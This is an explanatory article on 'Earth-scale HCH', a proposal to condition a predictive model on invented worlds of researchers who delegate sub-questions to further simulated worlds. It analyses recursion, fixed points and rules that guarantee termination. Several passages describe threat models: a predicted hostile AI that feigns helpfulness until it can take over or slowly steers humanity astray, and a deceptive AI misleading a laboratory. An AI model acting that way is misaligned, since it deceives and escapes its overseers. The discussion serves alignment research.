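# Simulated researchers who run their own simulations: recursion, termination and Earth-scale HCH

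## The proposal: predicted researchers who want predictions of their own

Earth-scale HCH is a hypothetical way of using a very capable AI model to produce research. The model predicts what a whole world of human researchers would write about a hard question if they had years to work on it, and those predicted researchers may pass parts of the question on to further predicted worlds. The name comes from James Lucassen's comment on Adam Jermyn's forum post *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). Both wanted help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, even when the systems are much more capable than people.

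Lucassen's comment puts one of two earlier ideas inside the other. Jermyn had proposed asking a model for the textbook that careful researchers would write after two thousand years of work. Some years before that, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had defined HCH, an imaginary process in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves.

### Predictive models and conditioning

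A predictive model takes some observations and outputs what an observer would most likely see next. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that large language models, which learn to continue text, are best thought of as predictive models of the world the text comes from. The 2022 forum posts call predictive models "generative models".

Conditioning means giving the model observations, real or invented, so that it predicts a world in which somebody made them. Suppose a model predicting a small town's newspaper gives equal weight to 100 possible histories of the town. In 90 of them, nobody builds a bridge and the paper never mentions one. In nine, the council builds a bridge and the paper reports the opening. In the last, there is no bridge, but the paper prints an April Fools' hoax about one.

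If we now give the model an invented front page announcing that the bridge is open, the 90 histories without that headline drop out. The other ten keep their relative weights, so the model assigns a probability of 9/10 to a real bridge, and its prediction for the next day's paper will probably mention traffic. The probability of a hoax rises from 1/100 to 1/10. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) gives the general rule that such a model returns worlds that satisfy the condition, weighted by how likely they were beforehand.

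A designer cannot rule out the hoax because they can specify only what people or instruments in the world would observe. Jermyn accepted the condition that there are physical newspapers reporting that a laboratory has solved alignment. He also accepted the condition that a camera ten kilometres above New York would take a picture consistent with people walking in the street. He did not accept the bare condition that the laboratory has solved alignment, because he could not see how to turn it into an observation. A commenter replied, and Jermyn agreed, that the newspaper report also fits worlds where the laboratory is mistaken or a deceptive AI has misled it.

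Conditioning a language model would mostly mean writing fake documents. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022) describes faking press statements, news articles and research publications about a sudden worldwide agreement to work on alignment. The designer starts the prompt with these, adds a paper title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030", and lets the model continue. Ideally, the continuation correctly summarizes what ten years of a global alignment project would have found.

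People in this discussion call the predicted scientists "simulated", which can mislead. Another commenter under Jermyn's post doubted that a model would simulate anything, since AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded structure without simulating the folding. Jermyn answered that he used the word loosely. He needed only a model that predicts observations as if they came from a simulation. The model would have to capture human patterns of thought with high fidelity and some basic facts about the physical world, such as that bodies are fragile, but nothing at the level of cells. A simulated researcher in this sense is a person whose work the model predicts, whether or not it computes that person in any detail.

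The same commenter asked why one would invent worlds instead of asking the model directly how to solve alignment. Jermyn answered that the model only predicts the next observation, so its reply to a question isn't guaranteed to be true. A designer who wants good research therefore has to describe circumstances in which good research is likely to come next.

### Patient Research

Jermyn published his post on 25 June 2022, and most of it concerns a character called Alice. If a prompt introduces Alice as the world's best alignment researcher and she gives good answers in an interview, the model may be predicting a helpful researcher, but it may equally be predicting a hostile AI that plays along until it can take over, or an overconfident human who happened to do well in the interview. To guard against the hostile AI, Jermyn mainly proposed inventing situations in which it would gain by revealing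 itself. He thought this would expose open betrayal but would miss an Alice who steered humanity off course very gradually, over a million years if necessary. His alternative was to leave Alice out of the prompt and describe a world where humans do the research themselves.

He headed this part of the post "Patient Research", and its prompt describes a history in which humanity agrees in the year 2000 to ban research on machine learning capabilities and to spend 2% of GDP on the alignment problem. Chips with more than 10,000 transistors become controlled substances. Software that performs optimisation gets the same kind of oversight as aircraft software, partly through chips that will not run unsigned programs. These arrangements hold for 2,000 years. People sometimes break the ban, but no violation leads to a system with human-level ability in any domain on a given benchmark.

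In the year 4000, researchers claim to have solved alignment and produce a textbook, with proofs that its methods work. Over the next century, people build proof-checking machines under strict supervision and use them to verify the contents. Researchers who did not work on the textbook also read it and confirm it to the best of their ability. The prompt ends with the words that introduce the textbook's contents, and the model's continuation is the textbook.

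All that checking helps guard against the equivalent of the newspaper hoax, since a wrong textbook is less likely to get through it than a right one, but it may not be enough. Jermyn noted that if alignment takes more time or money than the prompt allows, the most probable worlds that fit the prompt could be ones where somebody built a dangerous AI after all, or where everyone is confused. He suggested drawing several textbooks from scenarios with different timelines, resources and restrictions, comparing them, and running their proofs through checkers built in the real world. He also acknowledged that the plan assumes the model can stay accurate under whatever strange conditions the designer imposes and can cope with very long spans of time. If either assumption fails, he wrote, most of the exciting uses become much less plausible.

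### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano described HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", on 29 January 2016. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question he asks exactly as he would if he were asked it and had the same machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

Suppose the person is a mathematician whose task is to prove that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. She sees that she could take two factorisations of the same number and cancel their primes one by one if she knew that a prime *p* that divides a product *ab* must divide *a* or *b*. She asks the machine to prove this lemma.

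At the second level, the same mathematician receives the lemma as her whole task. She considers the case where *p* does not divide *a* and asks the machine whether there must then be whole numbers *x* and *y* with *px* + *ay* = 1.

At the third level she gets only that question. She knows the answer from Euclid's algorithm for common divisors, so she writes out the proof and consults nobody. Her copy at the second level multiplies the equation by *b* to get *pbx* + *aby* = *b*. Since *p* divides both terms on the left, it divides *b*, which proves the lemma. She sends the proof up to the first level, where the original mathematician finishes her theorem.

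Each consulted unit, together with the question it receives and the answer it returns, is a node. A sub-question is a question that a node passes on to help answer its own. The example has three nodes in a single chain, but it would have branched into a tree if the mathematician had asked for several lemmas at once. The chain ended because the third question was easy enough to answer outright, though Christiano's definition does not require any node to stop at that point.

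Christiano thought HCH was the best way he had at the time to define precisely what a person would judge on full reflection, but he said it had plenty of problems. HCH also assumes perfect imitation, which is an idealisation. If an actual predictor supplies the copies' answers, the whole process can be no more capable than that predictor.

### Lucassen's comment

Lucassen started from the idea that the people in Patient Research are counterfactual copies of us. We are proposing to solve alignment by predicting what researchers would write, so researchers like us who face the same problem will probably think of the same plan. He expected a ban on all simulation to make the predicted world behave strangely. A narrower ban might be enough, under which the researchers may use simulated research on sub-questions but not to answer the whole alignment problem. Their own simulated researchers would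 work under the same restriction, "and eventually it bottoms out". He then recognised this arrangement as "Earth-scale HCH (ECE?)".

Lucassen and Hubinger later discussed a similar-looking approach in which the designer runs several simulations in parallel on different sub-problems and combines the results. In that approach the designer divides the problem once, from outside, whereas in Earth-scale HCH the researchers in each world divide their own question as they see fit, after working on it long enough to know what they are missing.

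Replacing the person at each node with a world also changes what a node can do. Christiano's Hugh has his machine by definition, and he uses it only to ask and answer questions. A world of researchers has governments and chip factories, and unless the designer supplies a machine from outside, its inhabitants have to build the predictive model before they can consult anyone. Lucassen did not say which arrangement he had in mind. He then asked only why we don't use our generative model to run HCH, which could also mean the original version with one person at each node.

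It attracted him because it might relax the two assumptions Jermyn had flagged. Patient Research needs one prediction that stays accurate across twenty centuries of a history quite unlike ours. If the work is split across many worlds, none of them has to last so long, and the designer no longer has to invent a global ban that survives for two millennia. Something close to the present world, continued for a few years, might be enough for each part. Lucassen said later in the thread that he leaned towards HCH because he wanted to simulate only worlds that are decently probable given today's state; he feared that a hostile AI might be behind the improbable ones. Lucassen and Hubinger guess that in a 1,000-year simulation under weak conditions, the predicted world would probably build a misaligned AI at some point, whereas ten years might be fine.

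These reasons make the idea attractive, but they are far from showing that it would work. It saves time only to the extent that worlds working separately on parts of a problem can replace one world working on it for longer.

### Three rules for the researchers inside

A designer has to decide what simulated researchers may do with predictive models of their own. The most permissive rule lets them use these models however they like. They could then pass the question they were asked on to simulated researchers of their own, who could do the same. Would anyone in the chain do the research, and would an answer ever come back? If the model produced an answer that was consistent at every level, would it be the only such answer?

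Alternatively, the designer can forbid the predicted researchers from running simulations. Patient Research nearly does this already, because its world bans chips with more than 10,000 transistors, which leaves very little hardware to run a predictive model on. Jermyn preferred this because he expected that a world with the hardware to run HCH would lose control of unsafe AI. He granted that outlawing simulation would produce odd societies, perhaps one with a powerful religion that distrusts computers, but he saw no reason why such people could not solve alignment. The designer can also put the prohibition in the model instead of in the predicted world's laws. Lucassen and Hubinger assume a model whose predictions assume that humans never read the output of its copies inside the simulation.

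Jermyn returned to this in the discussion of his follow-up post, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022). He thought that a designer has to avoid fixed points, answers that are consistent with the model's predictions about its own answers, and that this rules out any recursion in which the model simulates itself. The designer then needs another way for research from the future to appear in an earlier world, and the model may well conclude that a malicious AI put it there. How improbable is a world whose excellent alignment researchers never use this tool, and what else might the model add to that world to explain why they don't? Could researchers in a single world without such help finish the work in a period short enough for the model to predict reliably?

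Lucassen's rule, which permits simulated research on sub-questions only, lies between these two. He said that the process eventually ends but gave no argument for this, and much depends on what counts as a sub-question. May researchers in a predicted world delegate all of alignment except one minor theorem? Who in that world decides, and what stops the researchers from breaking the rule to get an answer sooner? The designer would also want to know how many worlds the tree needs before its lowest nodes can answer unaided, and whether alignment can be divided into parts that separate groups can work on without seeing the whole.

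## Unrestricted recursion: endless regress and answers that are not unique

If simulated researchers may pass on any question they like, the answer to a question can depend on itself, and the definition of HCH may then fail to settle what the answer is. It helps to write the definition as an equation. Let M(Q) be the answer that the machine gives to a question Q, and let H(Q, M) be the answer that a researcher gives to Q when she has the machine M on her desk. Christiano's definition requires the two to agree:

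M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

A machine that meets this requirement is a consistent solution, or fixed point. H can stand for one person or, in the Earth-scale version, for a whole world of researchers that receives Q and sends back a report. Suppose first that H is deterministic, so that the same researcher with the same question and machine always writes the same answer.

### Running the definition and solving the equation

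We can use the definition by running it. We put the question to a copy of the researcher. Whenever she consults the machine, we pause her, put her question to another copy, and let her continue when the answer comes back. This produces an answer only if every chain of consultations ends.

The other way is to look, by any method, for a machine that satisfies the equation. We can picture M as a huge table with one row for each possible question. If we fill the table with arbitrary answers and the researcher works through every question using it as her machine, her answers make a new table. A consistent solution is a table that this process leaves unchanged.

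This can work, as it does for the mathematician who wanted to prove unique factorisation. Suppose her first table contains only nonsense. After one pass, the row about *px* + *ay* = 1 contains a correct proof, because she answers that question without looking anything up. After the second pass, the row for the lemma is also correct, and after the third, so is the row for the theorem. These rows don't change in later passes, and they end up the same whatever nonsense we started with. Running the definition gives the same answers. Both methods work because her questions are well-founded, which means that every chain of consultations reaches a question the researcher answers alone after finitely many steps.

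Without this property, the two methods can give different results. Suppose the answer is a number. The researcher's own estimate is 10, but she puts the same question to the machine and reports the average of its answer and hers. Running the definition never ends, since each copy consults another. But the equation M(Q) = (10 + M(Q))/2 has exactly one solution, 10, and a table that starts at 0 moves to 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and converges to 10. So a computation that never ends can still have a definite answer, although this depends on how the researcher uses the machine's answer.

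There is also no general way to find out whether a chain will end. Suppose a researcher receives a description of a computer partway through a program. She works out the next step by hand and asks the machine what the program will eventually print if it continues from there. If the program has already stopped, she reads off the result. Her chain of consultations ends if and only if the program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program. A commenter under *Conditioning Generative Models* raised this "halting problem" as an objection to simulating worlds. Jermyn did not think it relevant, and the commenter later dropped the point. Jermyn was probably right about a single prediction of a single world, but the problem arises once nodes may consult further nodes without limit, in questions of any length.

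### Relays, circles and contradictions

The simplest failure occurs when a researcher passes her question to the machine and copies out the reply. For her, H(Q, M) = M(Q), so the equation becomes M(Q) = M(Q). Running the definition creates an endless chain of copies, each waiting for the next one's reply. Every possible table solves the equation, because she returns whatever the table contains. A correct textbook on alignment, a blank page, and a textbook with errors that nobody would notice are all consistent answers.

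Commenters discussed this case under Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a repost of his 2016 definition. Vaniver described it as an infinite tower that never does any work, and Richard_Kennaway asked how the recursion could ever stop. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of him given the same question must do so too. H(Q, M) depends only on the question and the machine, so a copy further down could answer alone only if it received a different question. If Hugh passes the question on unchanged, every copy does the same and none of them answers it.

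Simulated researchers might well behave like this. Lucassen expected them to think of the same plan as their designers, and if the researchers in each world decide it is best to request the textbook from another world, nobody writes it.

A circle of questions has much the same effect, even if no researcher passes on her own question. Suppose two mathematical statements, A and B, are both false, and each follows easily from the other. A researcher who has to prove A notices that it follows from B, so she asks the machine about B. Her copy, working on B, notices that it follows from A and asks about A. Both act sensibly, and neither can see from her own question that there is a circle. If they report only "proved" or "not proved", the equation requires M(A) = M(B), so "proved" for both is a consistent solution even though both statements are false. Vaniver suggested that Hugh could send the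 list of earlier questions with each new one, in case of circles like this.

The researchers could also avoid this particular mistake by returning whole proofs. The proof of A would then contain the proof of B plus at least one more line, and vice versa. Each proof would have to be longer than itself, which is impossible for a finite text, so the researchers could no longer return the false verdicts. Most research doesn't come with complete proofs, however. For example, one world might recommend a training method because another world evaluated it favourably, when that evaluation assumed that the method works.

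There are also questions for which the equation has no solution. Suppose Q is "Will the machine answer no to this question?" An honest researcher looks up the machine's answer. If she finds "no", the true answer is "yes", and if she finds "yes", the true answer is "no", so she always writes the opposite of what she finds. Any honest person who can look up the answer would do the same, so the entry for Q flips at every pass. Because the equation has to hold for every question, one such question rules out a complete table, although rows that do not depend on it can still settle.

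### The universal answer

In the same discussion, the commenter cousin_it raised the more worrying possibility that HCH might return a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes the person reading it into returning the same text. Suppose every row of the table contains this text. If the researcher consults the table at least once on every question, she will read the text each time and copy it into every row of the new table. The table comes back unchanged, so it is a consistent solution, though a very bad one. This can happen even if the researcher is competent. Given a table of good answers, she might have returned the same good answers, in which case both tables satisfy the equation.

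The universal answer cannot fill the table in the factorisation example, because the mathematician proves the last step without looking at the table, and her proof is then passed up to the steps above it. But suppose she has the machine check every proof before she sends it off, and her copies treat their checks in the same way. She then consults the machine on every question, so a table filled with the universal answer remains a solution. The precaution looks reasonable at each node, but it removes the only nodes that ruled out this bad solution.

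It is unclear whether any text could do this to a careful person. In the Earth-scale version, it would have to persuade a whole world, or at least the people who write the final report. But cousin_it gave another example that needs no brainwashing, in which HCH could be irrationally convinced that God exists and that a proof of this can't be communicated. A researcher who trusts the machine more than herself would repeat whichever answer she found in the table, whether this one or its opposite.

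He then asked what the landscape of fixed points looks like, and whether an approximation to HCH would lead to the right one. Christiano agreed that when the queries are not well-founded, specifying H leaves a whole class of solutions. He thought that if one of them is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer". Without well-founded queries, two incompatible sets of answers can both fit the definition of HCH for the same person, so HCH does not determine what that person would judge on full reflection.

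Training a model will not necessarily select a good solution either. Suppose a designer trains the model to close the gap between its own answer M(Q) and the answer H(Q, M) that a researcher gives with its help. The gap is zero at every consistent solution, so the training score is the same for good answers and the universal one, and the result depends on where training starts and how it proceeds. Rafael Harth, another commenter, described a version that starts from the predictor's imitation of an unaided person, with each later stage learning from the one before. That seems a safer place to start, since the first table contains ordinary human answers and a universal answer would have to emerge from them in later stages. But Harth noted that the limit of this process would take infinitely many training steps to reach. For the contrary question, the answer keeps flipping, so there is no limit.

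### Reflective oracles

The contrary question has no consistent answer if the machine must give a definite yes or no, but it has one if the machine may answer at random. If the machine answers "yes" with probability *p*, the researcher, who writes the opposite of whatever it answers, writes "yes" with probability 1 − *p*. To match her, the machine needs *p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 1/2, and a machine that tosses a fair coin imitates her perfectly.

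This is not enough if she can find out the probability itself. She might write "yes" whenever *p* is at most 1/2, and "no" otherwise. Her actual probability of writing "yes" is then 1 when *p* is at most 1/2 and 0 when it is higher, so no *p* is correct.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way round this while studying programs that play games against each other. If each program tries to predict its opponent by running the opponent's code, both go into an infinite loop. The programs in their paper consult an oracle instead, an imaginary device that compares a program's behaviour with a threshold. Let C be a program that is practically certain to stop and return either 0 or 1. C may itself consult the oracle, even about C. When another program asks about C and a threshold *p*, the oracle's reply O(C, *p*) has to follow these rules:

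- If C returns 1 with probability greater than *p*, the reply is 1.
- If C returns 1 with probability less than *p*, the reply is 0.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may choose its reply at random.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle, which they call reflective, obeys these rules for all such programs at once. The contrary case has a consistent solution because the oracle may randomise at the threshold. Let C be the program that asks for O(C, 1/2) and returns the opposite. If C returned 1 more than half the time, the oracle would always reply 1 and C would always return 0, a contradiction. If C returned 1 less than half the time, the oracle would always reply 0 and C would always return 1, also a contradiction. So C must return 1 exactly half the time. The oracle may then toss a fair coin, and C, by reversing the result, does return 1 half the time. Whoever asked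 the question learns nothing from this answer, however.

The relay shows that a solution can exist without being unique. Let R be a program that asks for O(R, 1/2) and returns the reply unchanged. If the oracle always replies 1, R always returns 1, so the reply is correct. Always replying 0 is also correct, and so is replying according to a fair coin flip. The relay now has three solutions, whereas previously any answer would do, and there is no reason under the rules to prefer one of them.

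The same thing happens in games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. The paper proves that players who choose their actions with the help of a reflective oracle will play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads them to it. For example, two drivers who meet on a road in a country without traffic laws are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and there is a reflective oracle for each outcome. The drivers don't crash, because they consult the same oracle, but whoever supplied it has chosen the side of the road. Whoever supplies the machine in HCH would likewise choose among the consistent solutions, perhaps without knowing it.

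The oracle's replies also have to be computed. Fallenstein and colleagues show how to do this for some finite sets of queries by solving a suitable game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct limit-computable strategies. A limit-computable procedure revises its answer until it eventually settles on one, but it may not signal when it has done so. Someone using such a procedure to produce a textbook on alignment would therefore not know whether the current version was final.

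### A world that simulates itself

A world that contains a simulation of itself also seems to lead to an endless regress. The simulated world must contain a computer running the same simulation, which must contain another such computer, and so on. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) uses this kind of argument to conclude that nobody can simulate a universe from within, however powerful computers become, because the top computer would have to supply the resources for all the nested simulations.

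David Wolpert's *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) proves that self-simulation is mathematically possible under certain assumptions. He considers a universe that moves in discrete steps according to deterministic, computable laws. It contains a computer that can run any program and whose memory can grow without limit, while everything outside the computer has only finitely many possible states. Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets these conditions. A peer-reviewed version appeared in a physics journal as *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025).

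To simulate its own universe, the computer needs to know how that universe starts, and this includes the program in its own memory. The program therefore has to work from a description that contains the program. Wolpert writes this as a fixed-point equation and notes that one might suspect it of having no solution. He gets one from a result in computability theory, Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can make use of its own complete text. An ordinary instruction shows how this is possible without an infinitely long text:

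Print the next phrase, then print it again in quotation marks: "Print the next phrase, then print it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints all of it, even though the quoted phrase is only about half of it. Wolpert uses the theorem to show that for any future time *t*, there is a program that takes in the initial state of everything outside the computer, runs for a finite time, and outputs the state of the whole universe at *t*, including the computer's own state. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Nothing prevents our universe from simulating the universe which is simulating it* (2026), the framework even permits closed loops of universes that simulate one another.

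However, the output always arrives after *t*. If the computer had finished by *t*, its memory at *t* would hold a description of the whole universe at that moment. That description would include the memory's contents and everything outside the computer, so the memory would hold a text longer than itself. The circular proofs above are impossible for the same reason.

This delay also lets a computer avoid the regress. Suppose it simulates its universe step by step at a tenth of normal speed. After 10,000 steps outside, it has simulated the first 1,000. Within those 1,000 steps, the simulated computer has simulated 100, the computer inside that one has simulated ten, and the next has simulated one. More levels appear over time, but there are finitely many at any moment.

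Wolpert's theorem answers the objection that nested worlds are impossible in principle, but it is of very little use to simulated researchers. His definition of simulation is so lenient that, as he points out, a computer could satisfy it by doing nothing until *t* and then copying down what it observes. A program that actually calculates the future would need the exact starting state of its surroundings. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* takes up von Neumann's point that a finite system can hold a description of itself if an outside agent provides one, but generally cannot obtain it by inspecting itself. The researchers would therefore have to get that description from their designer.

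Even with such a description, the researchers would gain no time. If they simulated the next ten years of their own world exactly, they would see their textbook only after they had written it. Richard_Kennaway similarly saw no clear gain from using HCH unless the machine can simulate Hugh faster than Hugh can think. Even a faster machine would only let Hugh see sooner the answer he would have reached unaided.

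Kleene's theorem does not solve the problem with the HCH equation either, because the program it guarantees may never return an answer. Wolpert's program does stop, because computing the state of a universe at a fixed time takes finitely many steps, whatever that universe's computer is running. The theorem also guarantees a program for the contrary researcher, which runs a copy of itself and reverses the result. But each copy must first run another copy, so the program never returns an answer.

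Nobody in Wolpert's universe can do the opposite of what an exact simulation shows them doing, because it shows them what they did only after they have done it. A predictive model takes shortcuts and might be much faster, so its predictions could reach the researchers early enough to change what they do.

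## Restricting recursion to sub-questions: when it stops

In his comment on *Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen expected the process to terminate if simulated researchers may request further simulated research only on sub-questions, not on the whole alignment problem. The process terminates if every chain of consultations ends after finitely many steps, so that an answer comes back. Taken literally, Lucassen's rule does not guarantee this, but a stricter rule would.

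### What the rule permits

The rule bans only one question, "How can we solve the alignment problem?" (W). It allows a chain of consultations of any length, provided nobody passes W on.

Suppose the first world receives W and asks a second world question A: "How can we tell whether a model is deceiving its overseers?" The second world realises that this would be easy if models reported honestly on their own reasoning, so it asks a third world question B: "How can we train a model to report honestly on its reasoning?" The third world could do that by rewarding models for passing a reliable test for deception, but it has no such test, so it asks A. The chain runs W, A, B, A, B and so on forever, even though each world asks a question whose answer would help it.

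A chain can also go on forever without repeating a question. Suppose researchers in one world develop a test for deception and ask a second world whether it works. The researchers there design another test to check the first, and ask a third world whether that one works. The third world's researchers design a test of their own, and so on. Each question is new because it concerns a different test.

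Lucassen probably meant the stricter rule that each world may pass on only part of the question it received. This excludes the relay, in which every world passes on its own question unchanged, but it allows both of these chains. It also allows a world to delegate everything except one minor theorem, and the next world to do the same with what remains. If alignment were a finite list of theorems, this would end after as many levels as there are theorems, but nobody has such a list.

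### A condition that guarantees an end

In the discussion under Christiano's definition of HCH, Richard_Kennaway suggested a better rule, that Hugh should ask the machine only questions that are "smaller" than his own "in some well-ordered sense" and do the rest of the work himself.

A set is well-ordered if every non-empty collection of its members has a smallest member. The whole numbers 0, 1, 2, ... are well-ordered, but the positive fractions aren't, since 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... has no smallest member. In the same way, if researchers in successive worlds pass down questions that would take four years, then two, then one, and so on, the questions get easier at every level but the chain may still never end.

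Suppose the following holds, whatever answers the researchers receive from the machine:

- Every question has a rank in some well-ordered set.
- Every sub-question has a lower rank than the question it is meant to help with.
- Each node asks only finitely many sub-questions.

Then the tree below any question is finite. Suppose instead that some questions have infinite trees below them. Their ranks form a non-empty collection, so one of the ranks is the smallest. Let Q be one of these questions with that rank. All of Q's sub-questions have lower ranks, so each of them has a finite tree. Q has finitely many sub-questions, so its tree consists of one node and finitely many finite trees, which makes it finite. This contradicts the choice of Q.

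If each node also finishes its own work in finite time, the recursion returns an answer. When the researchers are deterministic, this is the only consistent answer, as in the factorisation example, so a universal answer can't replace it.

If the ranks are whole numbers, the depth of the tree is at most the rank of the first question. But a designer can guarantee that the process ends without knowing any limit on the depth. For example, the designer could let the researchers in the first world study the problem for a year and then choose how many levels to allow below them. The process ends whatever number they choose. The first question then has a rank above all the whole numbers, and its sub-questions get the whole number the researchers chose.

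### Why "part of the problem" is not a rank

For some tasks a rank is easy to find. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organisation Ought, describes a person who must calculate 351 × 5019 with the help of others. She might ask them for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, then add the results to get 1,761,669. We can rank each question by the number of non-zero digits in its first factor. Her question has rank 3 and each sub-question has rank 1. The process stops if people with rank 1 questions always answer alone.

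In ordinary speech, one research question is part of another if answering it would help with the other. This definition doesn't rank questions consistently. For example, a test for deception would help us train honest models, and honest models would help us detect deception, so each question would have to rank below the other.

Ranking questions by difficulty is hard because researchers often can't tell how difficult a question is until they have worked on it. A helpful sub-question can also be harder than the original. Mathematicians sometimes prove a theorem by first proving a more general one. Similarly, researchers in a world where they can't establish whether one particular model is safe might ask for a general theory of when trained models have the goals their designers intended. That theory would help, but developing it may amount to solving most of the alignment problem, in which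 case the researchers have passed on nearly all of W as a sub-question.

### How identical copies can act differently

Kennaway's suggestion followed an exchange with Vaniver about the objection that perfect copies of Hugh must all act alike. Kennaway asked whether the last Hugh knows he is the last, if the recursion ends. He also asked what we gain over putting the question to one Hugh, if all the others only relay the last one's answer.

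Vaniver replied that the copies can follow the same strategy and still act differently, because they receive different questions. Hugh answers a question if he can, and if it is too complicated, he divides it and asks the machine about each part. Vaniver's example, a conjecture that Hugh reduces to lemmas and then to smaller lemmas, works like the proof of unique factorisation. The last copy stops because he can answer the question he was given, so he doesn't need to know what level he is on.

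This answers the objection that identical copies must act identically, but it doesn't establish termination. Vaniver said only that the strategy "looks like it will terminate", and it will if the lemmas keep getting easier. For cases where they don't, he suggested that Hugh pass along numbers showing how far he and his copies have subdivided the original question. The copies would then have different instructions as well as different questions, and the last one could know he was the last.

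A chain of relays is no better than one person, but when the copies divide the question, they do different pieces of work, and the first Hugh benefits from all of it. Kennaway objected that this only gets Hugh his own answer sooner, but even if so, that is roughly what HCH is for. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes HCH as an attempt to capture what a person would think after an arbitrarily long time. A Hugh who never died and kept perfect notes could in principle work through the whole tree by himself. The designers of Earth-scale HCH can't wait that long, so speed would be a considerable gain, provided that the predictions do arrive faster.

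Ought has the same problem with human workers. If consultations take real time, the whole tree has to finish within the time available to the person at the top. Ought prefers to pause the worker's time limit during a consultation and let another worker continue from the first one's notes. Simulated researchers who build their own model can't pause time in their world, so they have to wait for its predictions.

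### Counters, budgets and lists of earlier questions

The simplest way to create a rank is to attach a number to each question. A world that receives a question numbered 3 may pass on sub-questions numbered 2, and a world that receives a 0 has to answer by itself. This works whatever the questions are about. The circle of A and B stops after four steps: A with a 3, B with a 2, A with a 1 and B with a 0.

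A depth counter doesn't limit how many questions the researchers in each world ask. With three levels of consultation, a branching factor of 10 requires 1,000 worlds at the bottom level, and a branching factor of 100 requires a million. The counter also sets the same depth limit for every part of the problem, so an easy branch may not use all its levels while a difficult one runs out.

A budget limits the total instead. In Ought's version, each question comes with a maximum number of calls to a human worker. Whoever receives the question decides how many of those calls each sub-question may use, and any unused calls come back with the answer.

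Suppose that a designer gives a predicted world 1,000 researcher-days to find out how to train a model that does not deceive its overseers. That is less than three years of work for one person, or one day for a world with a thousand researchers, so a real Earth-scale budget would be much larger. The first world spends 200 days on dividing up the problem and later combining the results, and it distributes the other 800 among three sub-questions:

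| Level | Question | Days received | Days spent there | Days passed on |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | How can we train a model not to deceive its overseers? | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | How can we detect deception? | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | How can we train honest reports? | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| 2 | Why did earlier methods fail? | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | Three questions about tests for deception | 100 each | 100 each | 0 |
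| 3 | Two questions about training | 90 each | 90 each | 0 |

The nine worlds spend exactly 1,000 days in total. One of the two questions about training could be "How can we detect deception?" again. The world that receives it has 90 days and must use them for its own work, so the question repeats only once. If one of the worlds studying tests needs only 60 of its 100 days, it returns the other 40 to the world that consulted it, which can use them for another question.

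The budget guarantees an end only if each node has to use some minimum amount. Otherwise a world could pass on all 1,000 days, and the chain could continue for ever. The same problem arises if each world passes on half its budget and there is no smallest unit. With a minimum of one day per node, the tree can't have more than 1,000 nodes, and ten successive halvings leave less than the one day another world needs. Ought's version has such a minimum because it counts calls, and every consultation uses at least one.

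The harder part is deciding how much budget to give each sub-question before anyone has worked on it. Ought considers a variant in which people can return to a question after answering it. It suggests starting with a small budget and increasing it later, so that someone can use the extra resources to revise the earlier answer. The total remains limited, and people in the first world can wait to see which questions are difficult.

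If each question comes with a list of the earlier ones, as Vaniver suggested, researchers who receive question A for the second time can see that they are in a circle and try something else. This requires them to recognise A even when it is phrased differently, and it doesn't help against the endless series of tests, where every question is new. There are only finitely many questions of limited length, so a chain without repetitions must end at some point. But with 100 different characters and a limit of 1,000 characters per question, there are 10^2000 possible texts, which is far too many for this limit to be of any use.

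The list is still worth sending because it shows researchers what their answer is for. But it covers only the chain above them, so worlds in different branches may do the same work. Vaniver expected that HCH might prove the same lemma thousands of times. Ought mentions saving each answer and reusing it when the same question comes up again, which would avoid this.

Finally, he proposed that Hugh could report that he didn't know how to make progress. Allowing this answer doesn't end a chain, because a researcher can always choose to ask another question instead. It helps when a counter or budget ends the chain. In the circle of A and B, the researcher in the last world has to give some answer about B. If he guesses, the guess may be passed up the chain and look more like an established result at each level. If he reports that he made no progress, the researcher in the world above knows that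 he has to find another approach or report the lack of progress in turn.

### Getting an answer and getting a good one

A budget guarantees an answer, but the answer may be worthless. Suppose we give a depth counter to the researchers who had no unique answer without one. If they merely relay the question, the last one answers it alone and the others copy her, so ten levels of consultation produce the same answer as one unaided researcher. The contrary researcher looks up the machine's answer and writes the opposite. If she writes "yes" when she has to answer alone, she writes "no" with a counter of 1, "yes" with a counter of 2, and so on. Her answer therefore depends on whether the designer chose an odd or an even number.

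Ought wants a stronger guarantee than termination. For any task and any achievable quality, some finite amount of computation should be enough for the system to solve the task at that quality. A system that terminates may not meet this standard, since a larger budget might only produce a longer bad answer.

Mistakes can also spread. Ought points out that the final answer will be wrong if the person at the top makes a mistake, and may be wrong if somebody lower down makes one and the people who use their result are not careful enough. More calls make at least one mistake more likely. If the first world needs correct work from all nine nodes in the example, and each is right 95% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all nine are right is 0.95^9, or about 63%. For 1,000 nodes that are each right 99.9% of the time, it is about 37%.

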